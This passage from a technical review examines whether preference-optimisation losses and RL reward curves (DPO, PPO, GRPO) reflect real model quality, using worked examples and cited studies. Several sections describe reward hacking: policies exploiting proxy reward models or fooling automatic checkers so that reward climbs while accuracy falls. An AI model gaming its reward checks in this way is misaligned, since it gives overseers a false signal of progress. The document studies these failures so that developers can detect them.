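Here ℓ is the policy's own log-odds for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and c is the reference model's error, as before. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. Setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss, so a loss below 0.693 means the policy ranks the pair correctly. For a pair with c at 10 and beta at 0.1, the initial loss is 1.31 when γ is 0 and 0.31 when γ is 2, so a low γ makes training push much harder on misranked pairs. Chen and colleagues tried nine values of γ from 0 to 2. When γ was 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction.

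They speculate that this happens because widening the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Near the starting point, the policy still writes much as the reference model does, so an improvement on the dataset's answers has a good chance of carrying over to its own answers. Further away, the dataset's answers no longer resemble what the policy writes.

The result gives developers a condition for trusting scores on fixed pairs, but no usable cut-off. Chen and colleagues measured distance in weight space, where the same distance can mean different things for models of different sizes, or for full training and LoRA. The win-rate experiment used one small model and one dataset, and with 500 judgments, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Distance also increased with training steps during the run. Varying γ helps separate the two, but it also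 changes the loss.

The over-optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues found, and the similar decline in Cohere's models, support the later decline in quality in this finding for larger models. They give less support to the early agreement between ranking and writing, because neither study tracked ranking accuracy in the same way.

A lower loss can also come from the choice of optimiser. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two memory-saving ways to train with DPO without computing gradients directly. The older method, MeZO, reached slightly lower training losses at some steps, but models trained with the new method did better in comparisons of generated answers. MeZO's loss fluctuated more from step to step, so some of its low values may have been noise.

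### Memorised labels

Wide margins on training pairs may mean only that the model has memorised which answer won. A large enough model can memorise even random labels, which contain no preference to learn.

Suppose a model has memorised random labels and gives every training pair a margin of m. If it is equally confident about new pairs, half its guesses will be right, so the expected held-out loss is

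$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-m})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{m})=\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{m}{2}$$

If m is 3, the loss is 0.05 on the memorised pairs and 1.55 on new ones. A model that had learned nothing would have a loss of 0.693 on both.

Real labels contain both a general pattern and individual votes, so training accuracy mixes learning with memorisation. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates them by testing how well an attacker could infer the labels from the model. With A for the attacker's success, the memorisation advantage is

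$$\big(A_{\text{trained, train}}-A_{\text{prior, train}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{trained, test}}-A_{\text{prior, test}}\big)$$

The prior is the pretrained model, which hasn't seen any preference labels. If preference training raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 80% on the training pairs and from 52% to 62% on the test pairs, the memorisation advantage is the 30-point gain minus the 10-point gain, or 20 points. Standard DPO had a clear memorisation advantage, while the advantage for the paper's privacy-protecting version stayed near zero. A developer could do the same subtraction with ranking accuracy to see how much of an improvement is specific to the training pairs.

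Testing on held-out pairs can show that a model has memorised its training labels, but it can't detect a bias that the training and held-out labels share. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports results for Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO on HH data with different shares of flipped labels. When the flips were random, reward accuracy fell from 63.3% in the first of five settings to 57.0% in the last. When the flips depended on answer length, it had already fallen to 51.7% by the second setting, and it finished at 52.0%. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors tied to length give the model a consistent rule to learn. If the held-out labels had the same errors, following that rule would raise the model's measured accuracy.

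### Answer length in summed log-probabilities

DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so length can create a margin even when training treats both answers alike. If every token's log-probability changes by d, the log-ratio gap is

$$d\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

Suppose training makes the dataset's general style more likely and adds 0.05 nats to every token's log-probability. A 300-token chosen answer then gains 15 nats and a 100-token rejected answer gains 5. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 1.0 and the loss is 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the lengths were swapped, the margin would be −1.0.

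When both answers become less likely, as they do under likelihood displacement, the effect of length reverses and a longer rejected answer widens the margin. Similar changes in the model can therefore produce very different margins on datasets with different answer lengths. Dividing by length removes this uniform effect, but Chen and colleagues question what the result means in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution. A simpler check is to compute the margins on pairs with answers of nearly equal length. If the margin mostly disappears on those pairs, length was probably the cause.

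### Best-of-N pairs

The way developers build the pairs also affects the size of the margins. A common method is to sample N answers to each prompt, mark the best as chosen, and take the rejected answer from the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the reward that a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

Their simplest case draws the rejected answer independently from the same base model. Let F(y) be the share of the base model's answers that are no better than y. The chance that y is the best of N is then F(y)ᴺ minus the corresponding power for answers strictly worse than y. If no single answer has much probability, the learned reward is approximately

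$$r(y)\approx(N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}$$

The margin between two given answers therefore grows in proportion to N − 1, even though the answers themselves stay the same. For an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, it is (N − 1) log 1.8:

| N | Target margin between these two answers | Chosen answers from the top tenth | Best-versus-worst pairs with both answers in the middle half |
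|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 19% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 34% | 6% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 57% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.82 | 81% | under 0.01% |

Drawing the rejected answer from the worst of another N answers widens the margins further. When N is 8, the target margin between the same two answers rises from 4.11 to 15.4. Usually, though, both answers come from the same N samples, so the better one is always preferred and there is no finite target unless the model limits the reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that with such a limit, the learned margins approach those for separate sets of samples as N grows. DPO uses the same loss with its implicit reward, so its target margins depend on N in the same way.

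The last column shows the drawback of a large N. Almost every pair compares a very good answer with a much worse one, and few compare answers of middling quality. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, meaning the dataset has fewer comparisons linking answers across the whole range of quality. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

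The target margin between two answers also depends on the other answers the base model writes. If 40% of them fall between the two, as in the table, the target margin at an N of 8 is 4.11. If only 10% do, with the two answers at the 80th and 90th percentiles, it is 0.82. Changing the base model can therefore change the margin between two fixed answers even if people's opinions of them stay the same.

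### Chosen and rejected answers from different sources

Developers sometimes take the chosen answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the Bradley-Terry loss recovers when the two answers come from separate distributions p₊ and p₋:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

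An answer gets a high reward if the source of the chosen answers is much more likely to write it than the source of the rejected ones. Quality affects the reward only to the extent that it differs between the sources. Suppose the chosen answers come from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The strong model uses a certain opening phrase in 30% of its answers, the weak model uses it in 1%, and their answers are otherwise identical. The reward for an answer with the phrase is then higher than for one without it by log(0.30/0.01) − log(0.70/0.99), or 3.75. Held-out pairs from the same two sources would show the same margin, but learning to use the phrase more often wouldn't make a policy's answers better.

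A model can reach high accuracy on the pairs and barely improve, even when the labels are objectively correct. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems. For ordinary DPO, it paired each correct solution with the incorrect one that differed from it most in wording. Reward accuracy quickly approached 100% in DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model's score on the MATH test rose only from 34.82% to 34.92%.

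Hwang and colleagues' own method, which rejects only the first wrong step of a solution, also brought reward accuracy close to 100% and raised the same starting model's score to 37.68%. A developer could not have used reward accuracy to tell which run was better. Hwang and colleagues consider the rapid rise in reward accuracy a possible sign of reward exploitation, and they found that both forms of preference training made the model's solutions less varied.

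They also trained Mistral-7B on corrected steps from different models. DeepSeek-Math solved more GSM8K problems than Mistral (71.42% against 63.68%), but training Mistral on DeepSeek-Math's corrections gave a score of 66.79%, compared with 68.46% for Mistral's own corrections. GPT-4's corrections gave 69.14%. These gaps are small for a test of 1,319 problems, and the model that supplied the corrections also located the errors, so the experiment can't establish that answers in the model's own style are better for training.

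### Equal accuracy with different margins

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with equal accuracy have similar margins, as they should if wider margins reflect better judgment. It used 60 small reward models, trained on about 100,000 pairs. Some learned from ordinary labels, under which the chosen answer should always win, and others from soft targets, which might set its chance of winning at 90% on a clear pair and 60% on a close one.

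There were three kinds of soft target. The intact targets kept each strength with its original pair, the reassigned targets shuffled the strengths among pairs, and the uniform targets replaced them with an average, all within groups of similar data. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, the results on 22,561 new pairs were:

| Soft targets | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Average margin size, compared with ordinary labels |
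|---|---|---|
| Intact | +0.003 | 90% |
| Uniform | −0.091 | 83% |
| Reassigned | +0.067 | 82% |

The reassigned targets produced margins 18% smaller than ordinary labels did, with nearly the same accuracy. Across five training objectives, the accuracy of every soft-target model was within one percentage point of that of the model trained on ordinary labels, while its margins were 78% to 93% as large. The margins are averaged as absolute values, so a pair that the model confidently ranks wrong also raises the average.

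Larger margins can also accompany larger score changes when an answer is edited. When Lin, Wei and colleagues changed an answer's length, sentiment or agreement, scores from Bradley-Terry models trained on reassigned targets changed less than scores from those trained on intact targets. Some of this difference comes from scale, because multiplying all rewards by 0.8 shrinks both the margins and the score changes without affecting accuracy. A reward model's wide margins may therefore reflect only a larger reward scale.

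Pukdee and colleagues find that learning takes fewer comparisons when the margin, the true difference in reward between two answers, is large, but their error bounds also depend on how well the comparisons connect the answers. Suppose a dataset compares each of eleven answers only with its neighbours in quality, and the estimated difference between neighbours has an independent standard error of 0.2. The estimated difference between the best and worst answers then has a standard error of 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, because the errors from ten comparisons accumulate. Comparing the best and worst directly could avoid most of that error.

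Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry loss weights errors by how often the dataset compares each pair. A model can therefore have wide margins and a low loss on common comparisons but still be inaccurate on a new distribution made up mostly of comparisons that were rare in training.

### Implicit and explicit rewards

A DPO model can act as a reward model because its implicit reward scores any answer, including one the model has just written. If those scores were reliable on new answers, developers could check quality without a separate judge. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

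A reward model based on Mistral-7B labelled the HH pairs, so the true preferences were known. The DPO and explicit reward models were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but the explicit reward model had one added layer that outputs a score. Its preference probabilities were closer to the true ones on validation pairs than the DPO model's, and it more accurately picked the better of two generated answers.

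The result helps explain why iterative DPO often beats ordinary DPO. In the iterative version, an explicit model scores several new answers from the policy, and DPO trains on the best and worst of them. Both versions start from the same labels, and a model trained on those labels can't add information about what people prefer. Other researchers have mostly credited the new answers for the improvement. Zhang and colleagues accept that these probably help, but argue that the explicit model also extracts more information from the original data.

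One likely reason is that an explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens, many of which have nothing to do with quality. Two answers with the same meaning can therefore easily get similar scores from the explicit model. For the implicit reward, suppose two 200-token answers have a true log-ratio gap of 3 nats, and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. The noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 4 nats, so the implicit reward scores the worse answer higher about 23% of the time.

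Two features of the experiment may favour the explicit model. The true preferences came from a Bradley-Terry reward model with a scalar output, which an explicit model of the same form could be especially good at imitating. Also, the formula Zhang and colleagues print for the implicit probabilities leaves out beta. If they trained at a beta of 0.1 and evaluated with that formula, a gap of 10 nats would become a probability of 99.995% instead of 73%, making the implicit model look badly overconfident. This would not affect its accuracy in picking the better answer, so the accuracy result is stronger than the calibration result.

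*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes DPO's weakness on new answers to poor coverage, and constructs an example in which a range of policies all have the lowest possible DPO loss. Reinforcement learning can score the policy's new answers with an explicit reward model, which extends what it learned from the preference data to text that no rater compared. In the paper's comparison, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. This result is consistent with the coverage argument, but PPO and DPO also differ in other ways.

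Some DPO variants have guarantees that require the data to cover only the policy the developer wants well, not every possible policy. But Barla and colleagues note that earlier variants of this kind need access to the distribution that produced the data, which a developer using a public dataset may not have. A separate reward model is more practical for scoring new answers, though its scores also become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

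## Whether reward curves in reinforcement learning are more reliable

PPO and GRPO sample answers from the current policy, score them and train on the scores. Their reward curves therefore describe text the model produces, weighted by how often it produces it. This removes the main objection Zhang and Ranganath raise to losses on fixed pairs, but the scores may still be wrong.

The same log also contains a loss curve, which is a much worse guide to quality than the reward curve.

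### The parts of the PPO loss

PPO trains a policy and a value network, which predicts at each token how much reward the finished answer will get. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, define it. Write s_t for the prompt and the answer so far, A_t for the advantage, R_t for the reward that followed, and ρ_t for the token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. A common form of the loss is

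$$-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big)\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V(s_t)-R_t)^2\big]$$

The left-hand term trains the policy. With ε at 0.2, a token with an advantage of +1 raises the objective only until its ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, so one batch of answers can't move the policy far. The right-hand term trains the value network, and c sets its weight. Trainers usually include the KL penalty in the reward by subtracting beta times each token's log-ratio to the reference model before computing the advantages. Some add it to the loss instead.

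None of these terms tracks the quality of the answers. Just after the policy has generated a batch, every ratio is 1, so the policy term is minus the average advantage, which many implementations set to zero by shifting the advantages. The value term measures how predictable the rewards are. Suppose each answer scores 1 or 0 and the value network always predicts the policy's success rate, p. Its average squared error is p(1 − p), so as the success rate rose from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, the value loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.25 and then fall back to 0.09.

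### Two groups of answers with the same GRPO loss

GRPO drops the value network. The policy writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and the average reward of the group replaces the network's prediction. With r_i for the reward of answer i, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes the GRPO objective as the clipped term averaged over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers, minus a KL penalty. The loss is the negative of this objective.

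Take four answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct result:

| | One correct answer | Three correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Advantage of a correct answer | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Sum of the four advantages | 0 | 0 |
| Policy loss at the first update | 0 | 0 |

The model with three correct answers is three times as successful as the other, but their losses are identical because subtracting the mean makes the advantages add up to zero. The gradient is still nonzero because it weights a different direction in parameter space for each answer by that answer's advantage. The update therefore still makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

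*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO generates new answers during training, which keeps the ratios close to 1. The policy loss therefore stays near zero for the whole run, not only at the first step.

If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no policy gradient. The loss therefore doesn't show whether all four answers failed or all four succeeded.

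Some versions, such as the objective in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), weight every token equally instead of every answer. The advantages then no longer cancel, but the loss depends on answer length. Suppose one of four answers is correct, a success rate of 25%. The loss is +0.35 if the correct answer has 100 tokens and the wrong ones have 300 each, but −0.58 if the correct answer has 300 tokens and the wrong ones have 100 each.

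### Why the loss can rise during a good run

With the policy term near zero, most of what remains in the logged loss is the KL penalty. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) gives the usual estimate for one token:

$$\hat D=e^{u}-u-1,\qquad u=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

This is zero when the two models agree and positive when they differ. Doubling a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.19, and halving it to 0.1 adds 0.31.

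Training starts at the reference model, so the penalty starts at zero and can only rise. Suppose a run raises the success rate from 25% to 75% while the estimate climbs to 0.05 per token. With a beta of 0.04, the logged loss rises from 0 to 0.002. A second run with a learning rate so low that the policy hardly changes would keep its loss near zero, so a developer who picked the run with the lower loss would choose the model that had learned almost nothing.

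### Reward-model scores and the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic test of whether a rising reward means better answers. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and also scored the answers with the gold model, which isn't possible with human judgment at that scale.

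As training went on, the proxy score kept climbing, roughly in line with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning with PPO it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

the formula that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to win rates after DPO. The peak is again at log d = a/b − 1, and the gold score there is b times d. It is back to zero, with the whole gain gone, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

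Gao and colleagues modeled the gold score as d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. Small changes in b greatly shift the point where the gold score peaks. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 106 nats of KL divergence to about 403, and raises the peak gold score from 3.1 to 5.0. If the proxy score grows in proportion to d, a run against the weaker proxy stopped at 400 nats has nearly twice the proxy score of one stopped at 106, but its gold score is 2.0 rather than 3.1. The reward curve doesn't show where the two scores diverge. Gao and colleagues also tried to fit the proxy scores, but couldn't find a satisfactory formula.

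Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose true quality has a variance of 3 across answers and the proxy adds independent noise with a variance of 1, both normally distributed. A gain of 4 points in proxy score then means an expected gain of 3 in quality, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but expected quality still rises with proxy score. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues attribute this to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data but stop being better at lengths beyond it.

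"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty didn't help much. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping early, although the paper warns that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. The paper also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n with 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of only about 5.9 nats from the initial policy, and PPO had to move much further to get the same effect. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

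These results come from an experiment that used a model in place of people. The experiment does not measure any further gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

Later work supports the explanation about unfamiliar answers. Dai and colleagues sorted the answers from their reinforcement-learning runs by whether they contained any tokens that the reward model's training data would not support at that point in the text. When every token had support, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons, about as often as on its test set. When some tokens lacked support, it agreed on 58.10%, not far above chance. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew during training, so the reward curve became less reliable as it reached its highest values. Their remedy gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

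*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that earlier studies mostly take the proxy as given and don't examine how much divergence its preference data can support. It treats preference data and divergence as separate budgets. How much divergence the data can support seems the right question for a developer with a fixed number of labels, but the paper has not yet achieved its goal of accurate scaling laws.

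### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A more accurate reward model reduces the risk of a reversal, but it does not fully solve these problems. Accuracy measures only how many pairs the model ranks correctly, and training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose the policy generates three answers whose true rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Reward model A scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, and reward model B scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. A ranks every pair correctly, while B gets one of the three pairs wrong. But subtracting each model's mean score gives the best answer an advantage of 0.02 under A and 0.40 under B, so B pushes the policy towards that answer twenty times as strongly.

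Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. However accurate the reward model is, training is slow when the answers that the policy is likely to write receive similar rewards. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance over those answers to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold.

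They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B with prompts from UltraFeedback, and a strong reward model played the part of true quality. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and UltraFeedback's. A sixth ranked everything perfectly but squeezed the scores together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the following (three of the five mixtures are shown):

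| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

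True reward rose significantly more slowly under the perfectly accurate reward model, whose scores were squeezed close together, than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect models raised true reward more than training on the true reward directly. This advantage can disappear over a longer run, because true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may then fall.

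After one epoch, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.54 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. These figures are imprecise because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to make accuracy look like a poor predictor. Razin and colleagues say that the relationship with accuracy varies with the models being compared. They used RLOO for these runs. The effect of variance may be weaker with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and would therefore undo a uniform shrinking of the scores.

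In another of their experiments, they trained several policies against four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest of the four on RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. It also had the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most, without a matching rise in true reward. A developer who compared the four reward curves, even after rescaling them, would have favoured the least accurate reward model.

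A flat reward curve can also mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies can get stuck on mediocre answers. In a simplified model, the push toward an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30%, and everything else has −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push is 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The policy comes to favor the mediocre answer, the curve flattens near 0.8, and training can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would get the policy to the excellent one sooner.

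### Reward-model benchmarks and results after training

If accuracy is only part of what matters in a reward model, benchmark scores should predict the trained policy's performance poorly, and figures from 2026 indicate that they do.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tested an accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors unlikely to do harm, such as those where every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average. Its correlation with the gain was usually higher, but also stayed below 0.4.

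In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied answers tailored to individual users. They ranked six reward models on three benchmarks, then by the quality of a half-billion-parameter policy trained against each one with PPO. The rank correlations between benchmark and policy quality were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, with the highest for their own benchmark. None of these is significantly different from zero, because with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The results therefore don't support their description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor.

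The link between a reward model's accuracy and performance after training may look weak partly because the models being compared are so similar. *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasons, found a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and performance after training. All the models scored between 73% and 76%, so accuracy could explain little of the difference in performance. A score that also considered whether the stated reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947. If that result holds elsewhere, this score would be a far better way to choose a reward model. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still describes the relationship between accuracy and the resulting policy as poorly understood.

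### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, a program can often score the output by comparing the final result with a known answer or running the code against tests. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is the share of correct answers. If the scoring is accurate and the prompts are new to the model and resemble those it will receive in use, the reward curve is as close to a direct measurement of quality as any curve that training software logs.

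A reward curve is a reliable guide to success only if the reward measures the same thing as success. In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to write scripts that install a software project's dependencies. To avoid running every script, they had GPT-4.1 predict what the real check would find. A script predicted to run without an error scored 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted unresolved import. The benchmark counts a project as solved only when no unresolved imports remain. A policy that left ten in every project could therefore have a mean reward of 0.9 and a success rate of zero.

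Repeated prompts are another weak point. Kovrigin and colleagues had 228 training projects and went through them 15 times, so a rising reward could have come from memorising those projects. They kept 96 others aside, and the reward on these stayed close to the training reward, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. Other benchmarks show how far the improvement carried:

| Model | Repo2Run, of 420 projects | Terminal-Bench, of 80 tasks |
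|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 8 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 77 | 9 |
| After SFT only | 98 | 2 |
| After SFT, then reinforcement learning | 103 | 4 |

Reinforcement learning on its own more than doubled the score on Repo2Run, which uses different projects and a different test of success. The reward also rose when training started from the SFT model, but that run added only five projects on Repo2Run, which could be chance. On the broader command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, reinforcement learning changed little in either case. So the held-out reward curve was good evidence about new projects of the same kind but very little evidence about anything else.

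Then there are faults in the checker. Shang and colleagues note that mathematics rewards usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, and that unit tests never cover everything. Let p be the true success rate, f the share of wrong answers that pass and n the share of correct answers that fail. The mean reward is

$$p(1-n)+(1-p)f$$

Suppose a policy answers 40% of problems correctly, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The average reward is then 0.39, close to the true success rate because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the policy then finds a trick that gets half its wrong answers past the checker while its true success rate drops to 30%, the average reward rises to 0.62.

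*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case of this divergence in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and lists "reward up, eval down" among the symptoms developers should learn to recognise. Verma advises checking the separate components of the reward first, since a policy can earn points for good behaviour without getting the answer right. The suggested fix is to award those points only when the answer is correct. The book comes from one practitioner with one or a few GPUs, so it's better evidence that the failure occurs than of how often. Accuracy measured on a small test set can also mislead. A ranking based on 36 test problems changed when Verma extended the test to 500. Near a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 problems and 2 with 500.

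Training can stall at a fairly high reward when the reward gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only that constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Partial credit can also succeed where the stricter reward fails.

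Last, the mean reward can change because the mix of prompts changes during a run. If a model solves 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, its mean reward is 0.55 on an even mix and 0.76 when four in five are easy. Some GRPO variants cause a less obvious shift by discarding groups in which all the answers got the same reward. With groups of four and prompts of equal difficulty, the logged reward would rise only from 0.50 to 0.71 when a model improves from 50% to 90% correct, because about two-thirds of its groups would then be entirely correct and excluded from the average.

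### Conditions for comparing two reward curves

Two runs have comparable reward curves if they share the reward function, the prompts, the sampling settings and the treatment of the KL penalty. Any one of these can change the logged reward of a policy whose weights stay exactly the same:

| What changes | Example | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The policy always meets one of two constraints; partial credit or all-or-nothing | 0.50 or 0 |
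| Prompts | Half easy or four-fifths easy | 0.55 or 0.76 |
| Sampling | Two possible one-token answers, the correct one at 60%; temperature 1 or 0.5 | 0.60 or 0.69 |
| KL accounting | KL divergence of 20 nats, beta of 0.01; before or after subtracting the penalty | 0.70 or 0.50 |

Sampling settings include the maximum length, because a check will usually fail an answer that stops halfway.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose one run has a raw reward of 0.70 at 20 nats from the reference model, and another has 0.60 at 5 nats. With a beta of 0.01, their penalised rewards are 0.50 and 0.55. Both measures are valid, but only the penalised reward accounts for distance from the reference model, and a log entry labelled just "reward" could be either.

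Two runs with the same beta may also drift different distances from the reference model if one has the KL penalty in its loss and the other has it in its reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the usual per-token KL estimate is correct on average when the current policy wrote the tokens, but adding it to the loss gives the wrong gradient. This is because the per-token term leaves out how each token affects the KL at later positions by changing what the policy writes next.

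Raw scores from different reward models have no common zero. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and also rescaled them. The curves can then be drawn on one chart, but the steepest curve may not belong to the best policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the steepest reward curve after a similar adjustment, yet its policies did not have the highest true reward.

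## How alignment methods can be compared fairly

Researchers can't use training curves to rank DPO against SimPO or GRPO, so they compare the finished models' answers. But if they tune one method carefully and leave another at its default settings, the win rates reflect the tuning as much as the methods.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral-7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO and tested the results on 13 benchmarks. KTO scored highest on nearly all of them. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study used a fixed beta and a single model size, so KTO may have led only because the chosen beta suited it best.

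### Eight methods under one protocol

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Gorbatovski and colleagues ran eight methods through the same pipeline. Within each experiment, every method started from the same SFT model, trained on the same preference pairs and had a tunable beta. Four of the methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) have pairwise losses. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning, or ASFT) have pointwise losses, which also act on each answer's score separately.

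ASFT and ORPO originally had an SFT term in their losses and no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT part of both methods into a separate stage. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts. Both benchmarks use a model as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
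| ORPO after separate SFT | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| ASFT, one stage | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| ASFT after separate SFT | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| DPO after separate SFT | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO went from far behind DPO to roughly level with it. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because ORPO scored only 13.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and ASFT 11.4% when the SFT term was kept in the loss after the separate SFT stage.

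Tuning beta further raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4 when Llama 3.2 3B summarised Reddit posts. On the 8B chat task, ORPO gained 3.5 points and ASFT gained 8.3. Much of ASFT's apparent weakness therefore came from the lack of a tuned beta.

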